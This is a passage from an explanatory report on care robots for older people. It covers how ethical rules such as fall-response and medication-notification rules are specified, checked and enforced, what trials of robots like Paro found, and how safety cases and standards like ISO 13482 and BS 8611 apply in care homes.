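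A more practical repair is to add a response between calling an ambulance and doing nothing. The rules might then look like this, with invented times:

| Situation | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| The person agrees to a call or does not respond | Calls emergency support at once |
| The person refuses, or the answer is unclear | Connects a trained person by phone within 1 minute |
| The person is still on the floor 5 minutes later | Asks again and reports the answer to the trained person |
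| The smoke alarm sounds at any point | Calls emergency support at once |

These rules let a person judge whether the refusal is competent, as the nurse did with the refused tablet. They also partly provide what most of the ACCOMPANY focus groups wanted for Louis, a call for help if he stayed down. However, someone has to be available to answer calls, even in the middle of the night.

In stage 4, developers label situations in the robot's training data as obeying or breaking the rules. They also turn the rules into *guardrails*, software that monitors the robot while it runs and blocks forbidden actions. Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail for the repaired fall rule that blocks emergency calls unless the person assents or something of higher priority applies, such as a smoke alarm. This description omits whether the person is responsive, so a robot built to match it would once again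 leave an unconscious man without help. The description also omits the one-minute limit and gives smoke alarms a priority that isn't in the repaired rule.

This is probably loose wording in a summary rather than a fault in working code. But engineers work from summaries, and a fault that software had caught in stage 3 came back when someone restated the rule in ordinary English.

### A design that misses the deadline

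Stage 5 checks a model of the robot's design, drawn in a diagram language called RoboChart. In the example, ALMI's engineers have mistakenly let the robot finish its current job before it responds to an emergency. The checking tool finds that this design can break the fall rule and prints a sequence of events that breaks it. Each "tock" in the sequence stands for one minute.

| Time since the fall | What happens |
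|---|---|
| Before the fall | Mealtime arrives. The user isn't busy, so the robot tells her. A minute later, it starts fetching ingredients. |
| 0 minutes | The user is on the floor. |
| 3 minutes | The robot stops fetching ingredients. |
| 5 minutes | She agrees to a call, and the robot calls emergency support. |

The call comes a minute late. The trace also shows the engineers that the robot was late because it spent three minutes on the pasta. If it had stopped at once and everything else had taken the same time, it would have called after two minutes.

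Formal checking is very good at finding cases that human testers can miss. A team testing a real robot might never think to stage a fall while the robot is carrying pasta, but the tool searches through the sequences of events that the model allows. Once the model passes, other software can turn it into code automatically, which removes some opportunities for human error.

A successful check proves that the rules are consistent with one another or that a model of the robot obeys them, but not that the rules are right. Kolyakov and colleagues give an assistive robot five minutes to call after a smoke alarm, while Calinescu and colleagues give ALMI two. Either limit could pass every check, so choosing between them requires knowing how fast a kitchen fire spreads and how fast the user can get out.

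The check also assumes that the sensor readings are correct. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 people fall and lie unresponsive. The robot fails to see one of them and mistakes the sound of the television for an answer from two others. The repaired rule doesn't require it to call for help for these three people, so it can leave them on the floor and still comply. Only tests with real sensors in real homes can show how often this would happen, and deciding what to do about it requires a hazard analysis.

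### Principles learned from cases

People who write rules have to think of the exceptions in advance. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, developed a method that starts from ethicists' judgments of particular cases and uses software to work out a principle that fits them. *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* illustrates the method with a robot whose patient refuses his medication. The robot can notify an overseer, such as a nurse, or say nothing.

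The method scores each action by how far it satisfies or violates certain duties. In one case, notifying the nurse scores +1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, and saying nothing scores −1 and +1. Subtracting the scores for silence from the scores for notifying gives +2 for harm and −2 for autonomy. The ethicists agree that the robot should notify in this case. A program called GenEth takes a set of such cases and looks for thresholds that reproduce every judgment. For medication, it concluded that the robot should notify if at least one of these conditions is true:

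- Notifying is better by at least 1 at preventing harm.
- Notifying is better by at least 3 at providing benefit.
- Notifying is worse by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.

The table applies this principle to three tablets. The first row is the case above, and the others are invented.

| Effect of missing the tablet | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
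| He comes to harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | Notify |
| He loses a small benefit | 0 | +2 | −2 | Say nothing |
| He loses a large benefit | 0 | +4 | −2 | Notify |

Under this principle, any advantage in preventing harm outweighs any loss of autonomy. Sorell and Draper would presumably object, although telling a nurse interferes with the man far less than making him swallow the tablet. None of the duties covers whether he is competent to refuse.

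Taken literally, the last of GenEth's three conditions requires the robot to notify even when notifying is slightly worse on all three duties. Such a case may never come up, but nobody writing the principle by hand would have included it. As *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) explains, the principle is complete and consistent only with respect to its training cases. Anderson and Anderson accept that its verdicts on new cases are provisional.

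They imagine how a robot called ETHEL would use such a principle in an assisted living home. A resident who is busy talking tells it that he will take his medication later, and it accepts this because little is at stake yet. When it reminds him again, he ignores it. The robot explains his doctor's warning that he will soon be in pain without the medication, gets no answer and goes to find a nurse. In between, it fetches a book for someone and weighs its duties to the residents against a duty to keep itself charged. The robot compares all its possible actions again whenever circumstances change, so nobody has to write a separate rule for each interruption.

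The Andersons later built a version of this with Vincent Berenz, a roboticist. Their *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (2017) gives an eldercare robot seven duties and six possible actions, and their *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) reports running the method in simulation and on a real robot. A medication robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) also learns from examples, in this case the behaviour of moral exemplars. After three follow-ups, its options also include recording and reporting. Two ethicists reviewed how it behaved.

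The Andersons' method lets a developer trace any action back to the cases behind it. If a nurse thinks the robot called her for no good reason, she can look at the case that led to the call and say what was different this time.

To validate a principle, Anderson and Anderson propose an *Ethical Turing Test*, which counts how often the machine chooses the same action as an ethicist. Passing it would show that the robot agrees with ethicists, not that it serves the residents, who may weigh a little pain against an interrupted conversation quite differently. Anderson and Anderson also think it unwise to let such robots work in areas where ethicists can't agree. By that standard, a robot could remind the vegetarian bus driver to take his tablets, but shouldn't decide whether to give him sausages.

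If someone scored a fall in the same way as a missed tablet, the medication principle would handle it very differently from ALMI's rule. The robot would call for help whenever a call prevented any harm, so it would never leave an unconscious man on the floor, but it would also ignore a woman's clear refusal even when she had every right to refuse. GenEth learned the principle from cases about medication, and ethicists might well judge falls differently, so it would need new cases about falls before anybody used the principle for them.

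### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version of the guardrail idea. In its example, a humanoid robot with nine SLEEC rules helps patients with diabetes at a rehabilitation centre to exercise and keep to a diet. Separate software, called an enforcer, monitors the robot's readings and works out which rules apply. The enforcer then sends the robot its duties, which override the robot's own plans. Because the enforcer is separate, developers can change a rule without rewriting the robot's other software.

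One of the rules covers training sessions. When a patient isn't exercising, the robot gives him a minute's rest and then shows him the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions, in this order:

- If he did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages him.
- If it has already encouraged him, it asks him how he wants to go on.
- If the exercises have caused him a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

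In this system, an exception counts only if all the exceptions before it are also true. Suppose a man finishes every repetition but hurts his shoulder on the last one. He didn't do too few repetitions, so the first exception is false and none of the later ones counts. A minute later, the robot shows him the next exercise. Under the definition Calinescu and colleagues use, the last true exception decides the outcome, so he would get a nurse under the same rule.

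De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot wouldn't interrupt a session when a patient merely lacked motivation, and they leave severe problems to the rest of the robot's software. But the mealtime rule works the same way. The robot alerts a nurse to a risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, only if the patient is in REM sleep. If he is awake, the robot just reminds him to eat.

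The researchers tested the enforcer on 750 random combinations of conditions, and it chose the expected response every time. It was also fast enough for use in care, taking 76 milliseconds on average and at most 104. The delay grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but a set of about 300 clauses, many times larger than this one, added only around 300 milliseconds.

The perfect score doesn't show that the system would respond well in practice. The researchers derived the expected responses from the same reading of the rules that the enforcer uses, so their tests would have marked the injured man's next exercise as correct. They also entered the conditions directly into the system, so the tests didn't check whether a camera could recognise a sore shoulder.

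Four experts reviewed the rules beforehand and improved several of them, including one about a patient who wants the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm. They disagreed about whether withholding a patient's data without consent protects autonomy or merely follows the law. All four were academics in computer science and related fields who had published on SLEEC, and a physiotherapist might have had different priorities, such as asking about the shoulder first.

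De Sanctis and colleagues also tried the training rule on a real humanoid robot, ARI, which showed a user the exercises and asked how to continue. The prototype didn't yet implement time limits, so it couldn't have enforced the one-minute rest between exercises or a four-minute deadline for calling an ambulance.

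## What trials and field studies of care robots found

A robot can follow its specification and still not help a resident. To find out whether it helps, researchers compare people who have the robot with similar people who don't. This requires measuring how well each person is doing, but many participants have dementia and can't reliably say how they felt last week.

### Measuring how someone is doing

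The table lists the usual measures and the account of welfare that each comes closest to.

| Measure | How it works | Account of welfare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The person answers questions about mood or loneliness | Happiness, or getting what you want | People who can't follow the questions, or who have stopped hoping for more |
| Observed emotion | An observer times how long the person shows pleasure, anger, fear or sadness | Happiness | Feelings that don't show, and the rest of the week |
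| Symptom scale | Staff rate how often or how badly the person is agitated, anxious or withdrawn | Freedom from distress | The reason for the behaviour, and quiet misery |
| Quality-of-life scale | The person or a carer rates several parts of life, such as health and friendships | An objective list | What matters most to this person |

*Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care* (Loveys, Prina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 31 articles on robots and sensors. Researchers measured depression most often, in 12 of the articles, followed by quality of life in eight.

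Staff ratings are easy to misread. Staff using the short form of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, a common scale, rate how often a resident has shown each of 14 agitated behaviours in the past two weeks. Totals range from 14 to 70. For the woman in Virginia who made noise at night, a lower score could have meant that she was receiving care sooner or that she was more heavily sedated.

Measures of observed emotion don't depend on what staff find troublesome, but a resident who smiles because she mistakes mockery for friendly chat would score well for pleasure. Physical measures such as heart rate and the stress hormone cortisol don't depend on anyone's opinion, but heart rate also rises with enjoyment.

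The hardest thing to measure is whether people are getting what they want. A Dutch trial that Loveys and colleagues list used the Individually Prioritized Problems Assessment, which, as its name suggests, starts from the problems that matter most to each person. This seems a good idea, although someone else has to choose the problems for a resident who can't.

### Thirty-four trials

Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed randomised trials of robots that interact socially with patients. They found 34 studies with 2,476 participants and could pool the results of 20 studies. Only 14 of the 34 studied older people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Nine studied autistic children, and the rest studied children in hospital or other adults, such as stroke survivors.

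Because the trials used different scales, Kim and Jeon converted each result to a common unit, Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between the two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A *g* of 0.44 in favour of robots means the average person with a robot did better than about two thirds of people without one, if scores follow a bell curve.

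| Outcome | Studies | People | *g* | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 650 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.42 to 1.30 |
| Agitation | 4 | 484 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 | −0.26 to 0.89 |
| Depression | 7 | 620 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 | −0.36 to 0.76 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 472 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 | −0.86 to 1.16 |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 461 | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 | −1.11 to 1.47 |
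| Stress and pain | 6 | 504 | 0.53 | −0.48 to 1.53 | −1.57 to 2.62 |
| Social and communication skills | 5 | 151 | 0.45 | −0.52 to 1.42 | −1.66 to 2.56 |

Only the result for neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as agitation, anxiety and delusions, was statistically significant, meaning that its confidence interval excludes zero.

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the *average* effect across settings. A manager who is thinking of buying a robot needs to know about the effect in one more setting, her own, and a prediction interval gives the range for that. It is wider because it adds the real variation between settings to the uncertainty about the average. For neuropsychiatric symptoms, the standard error of the average works out at about 0.158, and Kim and Jeon estimate the variance between settings at 0.088. With six studies, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57, so the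 prediction interval is

0.44 ± 2.57 × √(0.158² + 0.088) = 0.44 ± 0.86,

or −0.42 to 1.30. Taken at face value, these figures imply that roughly one new setting in eight would see no benefit or some harm. A prediction interval that includes zero is therefore compatible with a robot that usually helps.

But there are good reasons to doubt the figures. When Kim and Jeon left out one study at a time, the result was no longer significant in five of the six cases. One of the six studies, by Petersen and colleagues, also contradicts itself. Its abstract says that anxiety and depression scores increased in the robot group, while its conclusion says that stress and anxiety decreased. Kim and Jeon read the numbers as improvements. If they were wrong, they entered the study's effect in the wrong direction. Without this study, *g* is 0.40 and the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.91.

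Kim and Jeon rated the certainty of the evidence with GRADE, a standard system that runs from high to very low. They rated it low for neuropsychiatric symptoms and very low for the other six outcomes. None of the 34 studies had a low risk of bias, partly because residents and staff know when a robot is being used. A care assistant who likes the robot may rate its users as calmer. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support routine use.

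In *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed dementia trials and found that robots significantly reduced agitation but not neuropsychiatric symptoms, the reverse of Kim and Jeon's result. Yet their estimated effect on agitation, 0.36, was very close to Kim and Jeon's 0.32. They used a less cautious method, which gave a narrower interval, and a partly different set of trials.

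Three of the six studies that Kim and Jeon pooled for neuropsychiatric symptoms measured only agitation or anxiety. Fan and colleagues analysed agitation and anxiety separately and found an effect of only 0.09 on neuropsychiatric symptoms. Taken together, the two reviews most likely show that robots, mostly the robotic seal Paro, make some people with dementia a little calmer. Neither review found that the robots improve quality of life.

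### No effect shown

The trials haven't shown whether robots improve quality of life. The interval runs from −0.41 to 0.71, so the average effect could be a substantial benefit or a substantial harm.

To show that a robot has no worthwhile effect, researchers first have to set a threshold below which an effect is too small to matter. If the threshold is 0.2, an interval from −0.05 to 0.10 would show that the robot makes no worthwhile difference, because every value in it is below the threshold. An interval from −0.41 to 0.71 would show only that the trials were too small or too varied to tell whether it does.

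The quality-of-life trials varied. One used a questionnaire about frailty. Another found that people at a day centre who used Paro did slightly worse than those who didn't. A Norwegian trial found a benefit only among residents with severe dementia. That could be a real difference or chance, since researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find one that improved.

An average can also hide large differences between people. If a robot delights a third of residents, annoys another third and bores the rest, its average effect may be close to zero. A nurse could still do some good by offering the robot to each resident and watching how they respond.

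### A robot seal and a toy seal

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger trial of Paro than any before it. The researchers recruited 415 residents with dementia from 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia, and randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. In nine homes, residents had Paro to themselves for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. In ten homes, they had the same seal with its robotic features disabled, which made it a plush toy. In the other nine, they had usual care.

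A research assistant gave the resident the Paro seal using a fixed script, left, and came back for it 15 minutes later. In most earlier studies a person had stayed to encourage the resident, so nobody could tell whether the robot or the person had caused any benefit. The comparison with the toy also helps isolate the robot's effect, because a resident given Paro also gets something soft to hold and a visit from whoever brings it.

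Observers coded videos of the residents, and care staff filled in the agitation scale. The table shows the results after ten weeks, with significant differences expressed in standard deviations.

| Measure | Paro against the toy | Paro against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | Paro better (0.61) | Not compared |
| Talking | Paro better (0.29) | Not compared |
| Pleasure on video | No significant difference | Paro better (0.20) |
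| Agitation on video | No significant difference | Paro better (0.12) |
| Agitation rated by staff | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The largest advantage was in how much residents looked at the seal. Looking is a form of engagement, and engagement can increase without improving welfare, as it can when companion apps discourage people from leaving. Engagement may still have some value here, because at other times many residents were sitting, lying down, asleep or walking about aimlessly.

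Much of the pleasure came from novelty. Paro's advantage over usual care fell from 0.78 in the first week to 0.60 in the fifth and 0.35 in the tenth, and was no longer detectable five weeks after the sessions ended.

Anger also rose in the Paro group in the first and fifth weeks, compared with usual care. In the videos, a small number of residents seemed to account for most of the rise. They seemed annoyed that the seal had interrupted what they were doing, that fellow residents kept handling it, or that somebody took it away, rather than angry with the seal itself. A resident who was angry at losing the seal probably liked it, but an observer coding emotions would still record anger.

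The videos and the staff ratings gave different results for agitation, possibly because 15 calm minutes make little difference to a resident's agitation over a fortnight. Many staff also never filled in the rating form, and the researchers often had to reuse a resident's previous score, which makes any change harder to detect. The researchers gave each video coder only one group, to keep coders from knowing about the others, so a difference between coders could look like a difference between groups. However, the coders agreed very closely when the researchers checked them.

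Some of these results are much stronger evidence of no effect than others. On the staff scale, the interval for Paro against usual care runs from a 2-point worsening to a 5.8-point improvement. An improvement that large would be more than half a standard deviation, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful effect. For agitation on video, the interval for Paro against the toy extends only to about a fifth of a standard deviation in Paro's favour. The robotics therefore probably added little to the calming effect of holding a soft seal, at least during the session.

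Moyle and colleagues suggest that a home with limited resources could use a soft toy instead of Paro. They also say that Paro shouldn't replace staff time, though it might comfort someone while staff are busy.

The trial's researchers asked for each resident's assent before every session. Residents in the Paro group averaged 25.8 sessions out of 30, and those in the toy group averaged 24.1. Residents could miss a session for reasons other than refusing, such as illness, but most evidently didn't mind having a seal.

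### Paro without the carers

*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when staff leave residents to interact with a robot seal largely on their own. The researchers randomly assigned six Japanese group homes to hold one-hour sessions once or three times a week for a month. In each session, staff put the seal on a table in the common room, announced "PARO is here", and then stepped in only to help someone reach it or to stop anyone from monopolising it. The analysis covered 85 residents, 53 in the once-weekly group and 32 in the three-times-weekly group.

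A care worker rated 12 kinds of symptom for each resident by how severe they were and how much they burdened the carer. The three-times-a-week group improved by 1.98 points more on severity than the once-weekly group, with an interval from 4.10 points more to 0.15 points less. On carer burden, it improved by 3.29 points more, with an interval from 0.32 to 6.26. Only the difference in burden was significant.

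The clearest benefit in the trial went to the staff. This may well help residents too, because, as Inoue and colleagues suggest, a carer who feels less burdened may be more patient. But a burden score measures the carer's welfare, not the resident's, and it would also improve if staff moved a demanding resident to another home.

The trial has other problems. It had no group without Paro, because the researchers thought earlier studies had already shown that it works. The groups were unequal from the start, with average severity scores of 8.53 and 5.44. The care workers who gave the ratings presumably knew how often Paro was used. Staff also excluded residents who disliked Paro, so the results apply only to people who at least tolerated it. Paro's developer was a co-author, though he did not help choose the homes or collect and analyse the data.

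The pandemic stopped recruitment at 92 people instead of the planned 147, leaving the trial with a 59% chance of detecting the effect it was designed to find. Inoue and colleagues think a larger trial would have confirmed the improvement in symptoms, but it could also have shown that the improvement was due to which six homes happened to take part.

Residents could go to the robot seal or ignore it, so recording their choices could have helped show what they wanted. But the homes didn't allow cameras, and nobody measured how much each resident used the seal.

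### Robots that talk

Trials of Paro provide little evidence about the benefits or harms of a companion built on a language model, because Paro can't talk. It blinks, moves its flippers and makes the sounds of a baby seal, but it can't ask a resident about her childhood, give her bad advice about her tablets or tell her it will be lonely when she leaves. The trials of talking robots in Kim and Jeon's review don't help much either, since they appeared between 2015 and 2024 and most must predate the use of language models in robots.

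In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) randomly assigned 73 lonely people aged 65 and over, who lived alone in or near Tokyo, to four weeks with a small robot called BOCCO emo or to a control group. The robot reminded them of daily tasks and helped them talk with their families and with human operators. That may be an excellent use for a robot, but the trial can't separate the effect of the robot from the effect of this human contact.

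*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved in the robot group relative to the others, and participants credited the robot's company and the return of a daily routine. The review also covers interviews about a companion robot that, unlike the first, used a language model, with 17 people in London and eight people in Osaka who had mild cognitive impairment. They liked the idea of company but worried about slow replies, awkward turn-taking, shallow conversation, privacy and losing human contact. Slow replies are especially a problem for people with poor memory, who may forget what the conversation was about while they wait.

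The pooled evidence is limited. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three randomised trials that measured loneliness in a total of 190 people. The average effect was a reduction of 0.67, which would be worthwhile, but the interval runs from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the agents could have reduced loneliness substantially, had no effect or made it worse. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) draws on 17 studies, eight of them of agents without a robot body, such as chatbots and voice assistants. All the participants were older people without cognitive impairment. A companion that helps a healthy 70-year-old might confuse someone with dementia, or might help them more because they don't mind repetition.

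### Whether robots save staff time

*Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 18 qualitative and mixed-method studies of humanoid robots in care homes and found that the robots often made work for staff. This weakens one argument for buying them, that a robot with no measurable benefit to residents could still give staff more time with them. In one study, staff had to push a heavy robot from room to room. Zora, a small humanoid, could hold a conversation only if a carer typed its lines quickly and accurately. A group activity with Zora took two carers, one for the robot and one for the residents, though often only one is free to run activities. Some staff in another study compared their robot to an extra patient with dementia.

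Robots also changed the work that staff still did. Staff who led a walking group for people with dementia used to choose the route and adjust the speed to suit the residents that day. When a robot joined the group, staff had to keep to its fixed route and pace.

The anthropologist James Wright studied the humanoid robot Pepper in a Japanese nursing home. According to Yuan and colleagues' summary of his work, carers had enjoyed inventing activities and had got to know residents by doing so, but with Pepper they had to follow its standard programme. Wright argued that this deskilled them and weakened their relationships with residents. Carers who were less good at running activities were glad of the extra variety. Some staff asked why the home was buying expensive robots instead of raising their wages. Wright's work also suggests that homes would need more carers if they used such robots widely.

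The main exception is a robot that monitored residents' safety at night and reduced carers' fatigue. Loveys and colleagues list what appears to be the same study, which involved two residents and four carers over four days. The robot's flashing eyes also frightened residents and disturbed their sleep.

The review probably makes robots in general look worse than they are. Humanoids usually need more help from staff than a robotic seal does, and most of the studies were trials of unfamiliar machines, with technical faults that developers may since have fixed. Robots could still save time. For example, a bed sensor that spares staff a round of night checks might save a lot, but Yuan and colleagues didn't look at equipment of that kind.

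Kim and Jeon consider Paro most promising when it is used with a trained member of staff in sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, two or three times a week. These sessions also take staff time. If one carer sat with one resident for half an hour three times a week, a home with 20 such residents would need 30 hours of staff time a week. Groups of five would cut that to six hours. Kim and Jeon found no studies of cost-effectiveness or long-term use that were rigorous enough to pool, so a manager can't look up whether the sessions would be worth the staff time. She would have to record how long her staff spend setting up, charging, fixing and supervising the robot, and compare that with the work it spares them.

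Robots sometimes gave residents attention that staff hadn't. In one study that Yuan and colleagues reviewed, a man appreciated a robot that greeted him by name every day. He said nobody else at the care centre responded to him that way. A human operator remotely controlled the robot's side of the conversation, so the attention he valued still took somebody's time.

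## Safety cases for machines that care for vulnerable adults

Suppose a care home manager has read these trials and still wants a robot to watch her residents at night. She can't tell from average results in other homes whether it will be safe in her building, with her residents and night staff. Engineers in aviation, defence and the offshore industry face the same difficulty with complex machines, and often deal with it by writing a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) trace the British offshore industry's formal adoption of safety cases to the public inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*.

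### The parts of a safety case

An invented delivery robot, which carries laundry along a care home corridor, illustrates the main parts.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot will not injure a resident by running into her. |
| Context | It travels at up to 3 km/h in the ground-floor corridor, where some residents use walking frames. |
| Argument | It stops before it reaches her. If it fails to stop, it hits her too gently to injure her or knock her over. |
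| Evidence | Braking tests on the corridor's carpet, and measurements of the force of a collision |
| Recorded doubt | The tests used an upright dummy, so the sensors might miss a resident who is sitting on the floor. |

A safety case depends on the context of use as much as on test results. If the home moves the robot to the dining room, where residents push back their chairs without looking, the braking tests no longer support the safety claim.

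Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, define this kind of argument as a way to assure another party, such as a regulator. That party has to be able to find a weak step and reject it. They also list a six-step method that starts with the claim and ends with the evidence. A maker who started with the tests it had already run would probably claim whatever those tests happened to support.

A certificate differs from a safety case because it only records an assessor's finding that a product met a set of requirements. The assessor may never have seen the place where the product will be used. A benchmark score is narrower still, since it counts successes on a fixed set of tasks. Either can serve as evidence in a safety case, but someone has to argue that it applies. For example, if a fall detector finds 98% of falls in videos of young volunteers, its maker still has to explain why it would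 notice an 85-year-old woman sliding slowly off her bed in the dark.

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including the nuclear regulator and the aviation authority, on robots that inspect places such as railways and piers. Participants wanted a safety case to state its assumptions, cover failures as well as normal operation, deal with foreseeable misuse, and show that a human operator can step in when necessary. No care regulator took part, but these requirements suit a care home well. A robot working at night, for example, needs a plan for when the wifi fails and a carer close enough to respond.

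### What the standards cover

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and published standards list many known hazards. The main international standard for care robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. It excludes toys, medical devices and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h.

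The second edition of the standard, ISO's *Robotics*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts. Under that draft, makers address most hazards by designing out the danger, adding safeguards, and giving users information, and then check that these measures work. The information helps less in dementia care, because a resident may not remember a warning about the robot's arm.

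The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 limits its scope primarily to human safety. Its clause on mental stress takes up about one page of more than 120. *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops about robots that coach people in wellbeing, where the 22 participants worried more about emotional harm than about injury. The paper also notes that the 2014 edition of the standard doesn't appear to address psychological and emotional safety. BSI, the British standards body, tells consumers that ISO 13482 doesn't cover ethical issues.

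BSI covers those in a separate guide, BS 8611. The current edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), describes *ethical hazards*, or potential sources of ethical harm, and gives advice on reducing the risks. According to a summary of the edition it replaced, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), most physical hazards also create psychological ones through fear and stress. For example, a robot that approaches a resident's bed in the dark may terrify her even if it never touches her.

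### Finding hazards that nobody has listed

Engineers also look for new hazards with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A group applies guide words to each function of a system, asking, for instance, what would happen if the function came late or not at all. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to ethical hazards. Its guide words are *more*, *less*, *early*, *late*, *opposite*, *in addition* and *never*, and each describes a way the robot might differ from what its user expects.

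They tried it on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, at the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House. Five people took part, two of them online. They assumed that Ari had three functions:

- It reminds the user to take medication at a set time.
- It offers to set up a video call with a relative when the user's face and activity suggest loneliness.
- It suggests stretching exercises when the user hasn't moved for a while, and comments on how they do them.

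The participants suggested that if Ari keeps misreading a woman's face and offers the video call *more* often than she expects, she might begin to doubt her own feelings and decide that she must be lonely. They called this hazard erosion of confidence, and it wasn't listed in BS 8611. They identified their other new hazard by considering the word *opposite*. If the robot offers company only as a cure for a bad mood, she may come to associate seeing people with being unhappy. They also pointed out that some cultures value seclusion or stillness, which Ari would treat as a problem to fix.

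Menon and colleagues count 21 applications of ethical hazards, which cover about a dozen distinct kinds because many repeat. Loss of privacy and lack of informed consent, for example, appear under both the video calls and the exercises. Most participants thought they could have found the four simplest hazards of the video calls without the method, but probably not the three more complex ones, including erosion of confidence.

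This is weak evidence that EHAZOP works. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that they were the participants themselves, and no comparison group listed hazards without the guide words. They didn't rate how likely or serious each hazard was. They also ran out of time before reaching the medication reminder, although *late* and *never* are most obviously dangerous there.

But a care home could try the method in an afternoon with a night carer and a few residents. It would need one adjustment for dementia, because a woman who has forgotten that there is a robot in her room has no expectations for it to depart from. The group should therefore apply the guide words to other people's expectations too, which Menon and colleagues allow for by counting several kinds of user. For example, a son may believe that the robot will call an ambulance when it actually rings a bell in the office.

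### Benefit, autonomy and fairness

A traditional safety case is about avoiding harm, usually physical. Porter and colleagues propose a wider template called PRAISE, in which the top claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable. They define this as meaning that nobody affected could *reasonably reject* the decision to use it. The claim rests on four others:

- The system brings real benefits to the people who are supposed to get them.
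- It doesn't cause unjustified harm.
- It doesn't unduly limit anyone's autonomy.
- The benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on autonomy are fairly distributed.

The writers also have to be open about how they made their decisions and how the system works. For each group of people, they record the benefits, the risks and any limits on autonomy, then compare these across groups.

Porter and colleagues illustrate the template only with an imaginary robo-taxi service, but the comparison would also be useful in a care home. Suppose robots watch half of the residents at night. A resident without one gains nothing, and may wait longer for help because the carers are answering robots' alarms. PRAISE rules out any arrangement where one group bears only risk, so the home would have to compensate her, perhaps with more frequent visits, or change the arrangement. The night carer does fewer rounds,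 but might be blamed for an alarm that never reached her. Porter and colleagues mention the term "moral crumple zones" for people in this position, who are held responsible for things they could hardly control.

The autonomy claim requires that the robot doesn't deceive or pressure people, that they can agree to it or opt out, and that they can stop it. For a resident with dementia, an off switch meets the last requirement only if she can find it at night. Where it is impractical for people to give consent, Porter and colleagues would let trusted regulators give it for them. This makes sense for pedestrians who meet a robo-taxi, but it would be a poor way to decide about a camera in one woman's bedroom, because the regulator has never met her.

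In the last step, the people affected or their representatives discuss the arrangement and adjust it until none of them has to make an unpalatable compromise. Porter and colleagues warn against letting the most powerful parties dominate. In a care home, even a kind relative may do so. A daughter who represents her mother may herself sleep much better once there is a robot in the room, so the mother needs a second representative who has nothing to gain.

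### Arguing about welfare and about force

An engineer can make a fairly convincing argument about the force of a collision by driving the robot into an instrument, measuring the peak force and comparing it with a limit. People who distrust her can repeat the test.

Even showing that a machine will not injure people by bumping into them is harder than it looks. ISO noted in 2014 that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts. The 2024 ISO draft also warns that some of the figures it relies on, such as how fast people move towards a machine, may not suit elderly people and children. A push that only annoys a healthy man of 40 could break the hip of a woman with osteoporosis, so the safety claim depends on who is near the machine.

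A claim about welfare depends much more on the person, and it can't be tested by driving the robot into a measuring instrument. Porter and colleagues leave open how to measure a benefit's importance to the people who receive it, though they suggest asking them. They also leave open how to measure psychological harm and how much of it would be tolerable. The trials don't provide the missing evidence, so a maker can't support a general claim that its robot improves residents' lives. Porter and colleagues quote Hansson, who writes about the ethics of risk, as saying that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

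A home can still argue for smaller, checkable claims about one person over a few weeks, such as "she gets up at night as often as she used to" or "her son visits as often as before". Several claims like these wouldn't prove that her life is going well, but if one turned out to be false, the home would have a reason to investigate, and perhaps to take the robot away.

### A robot that watches at night

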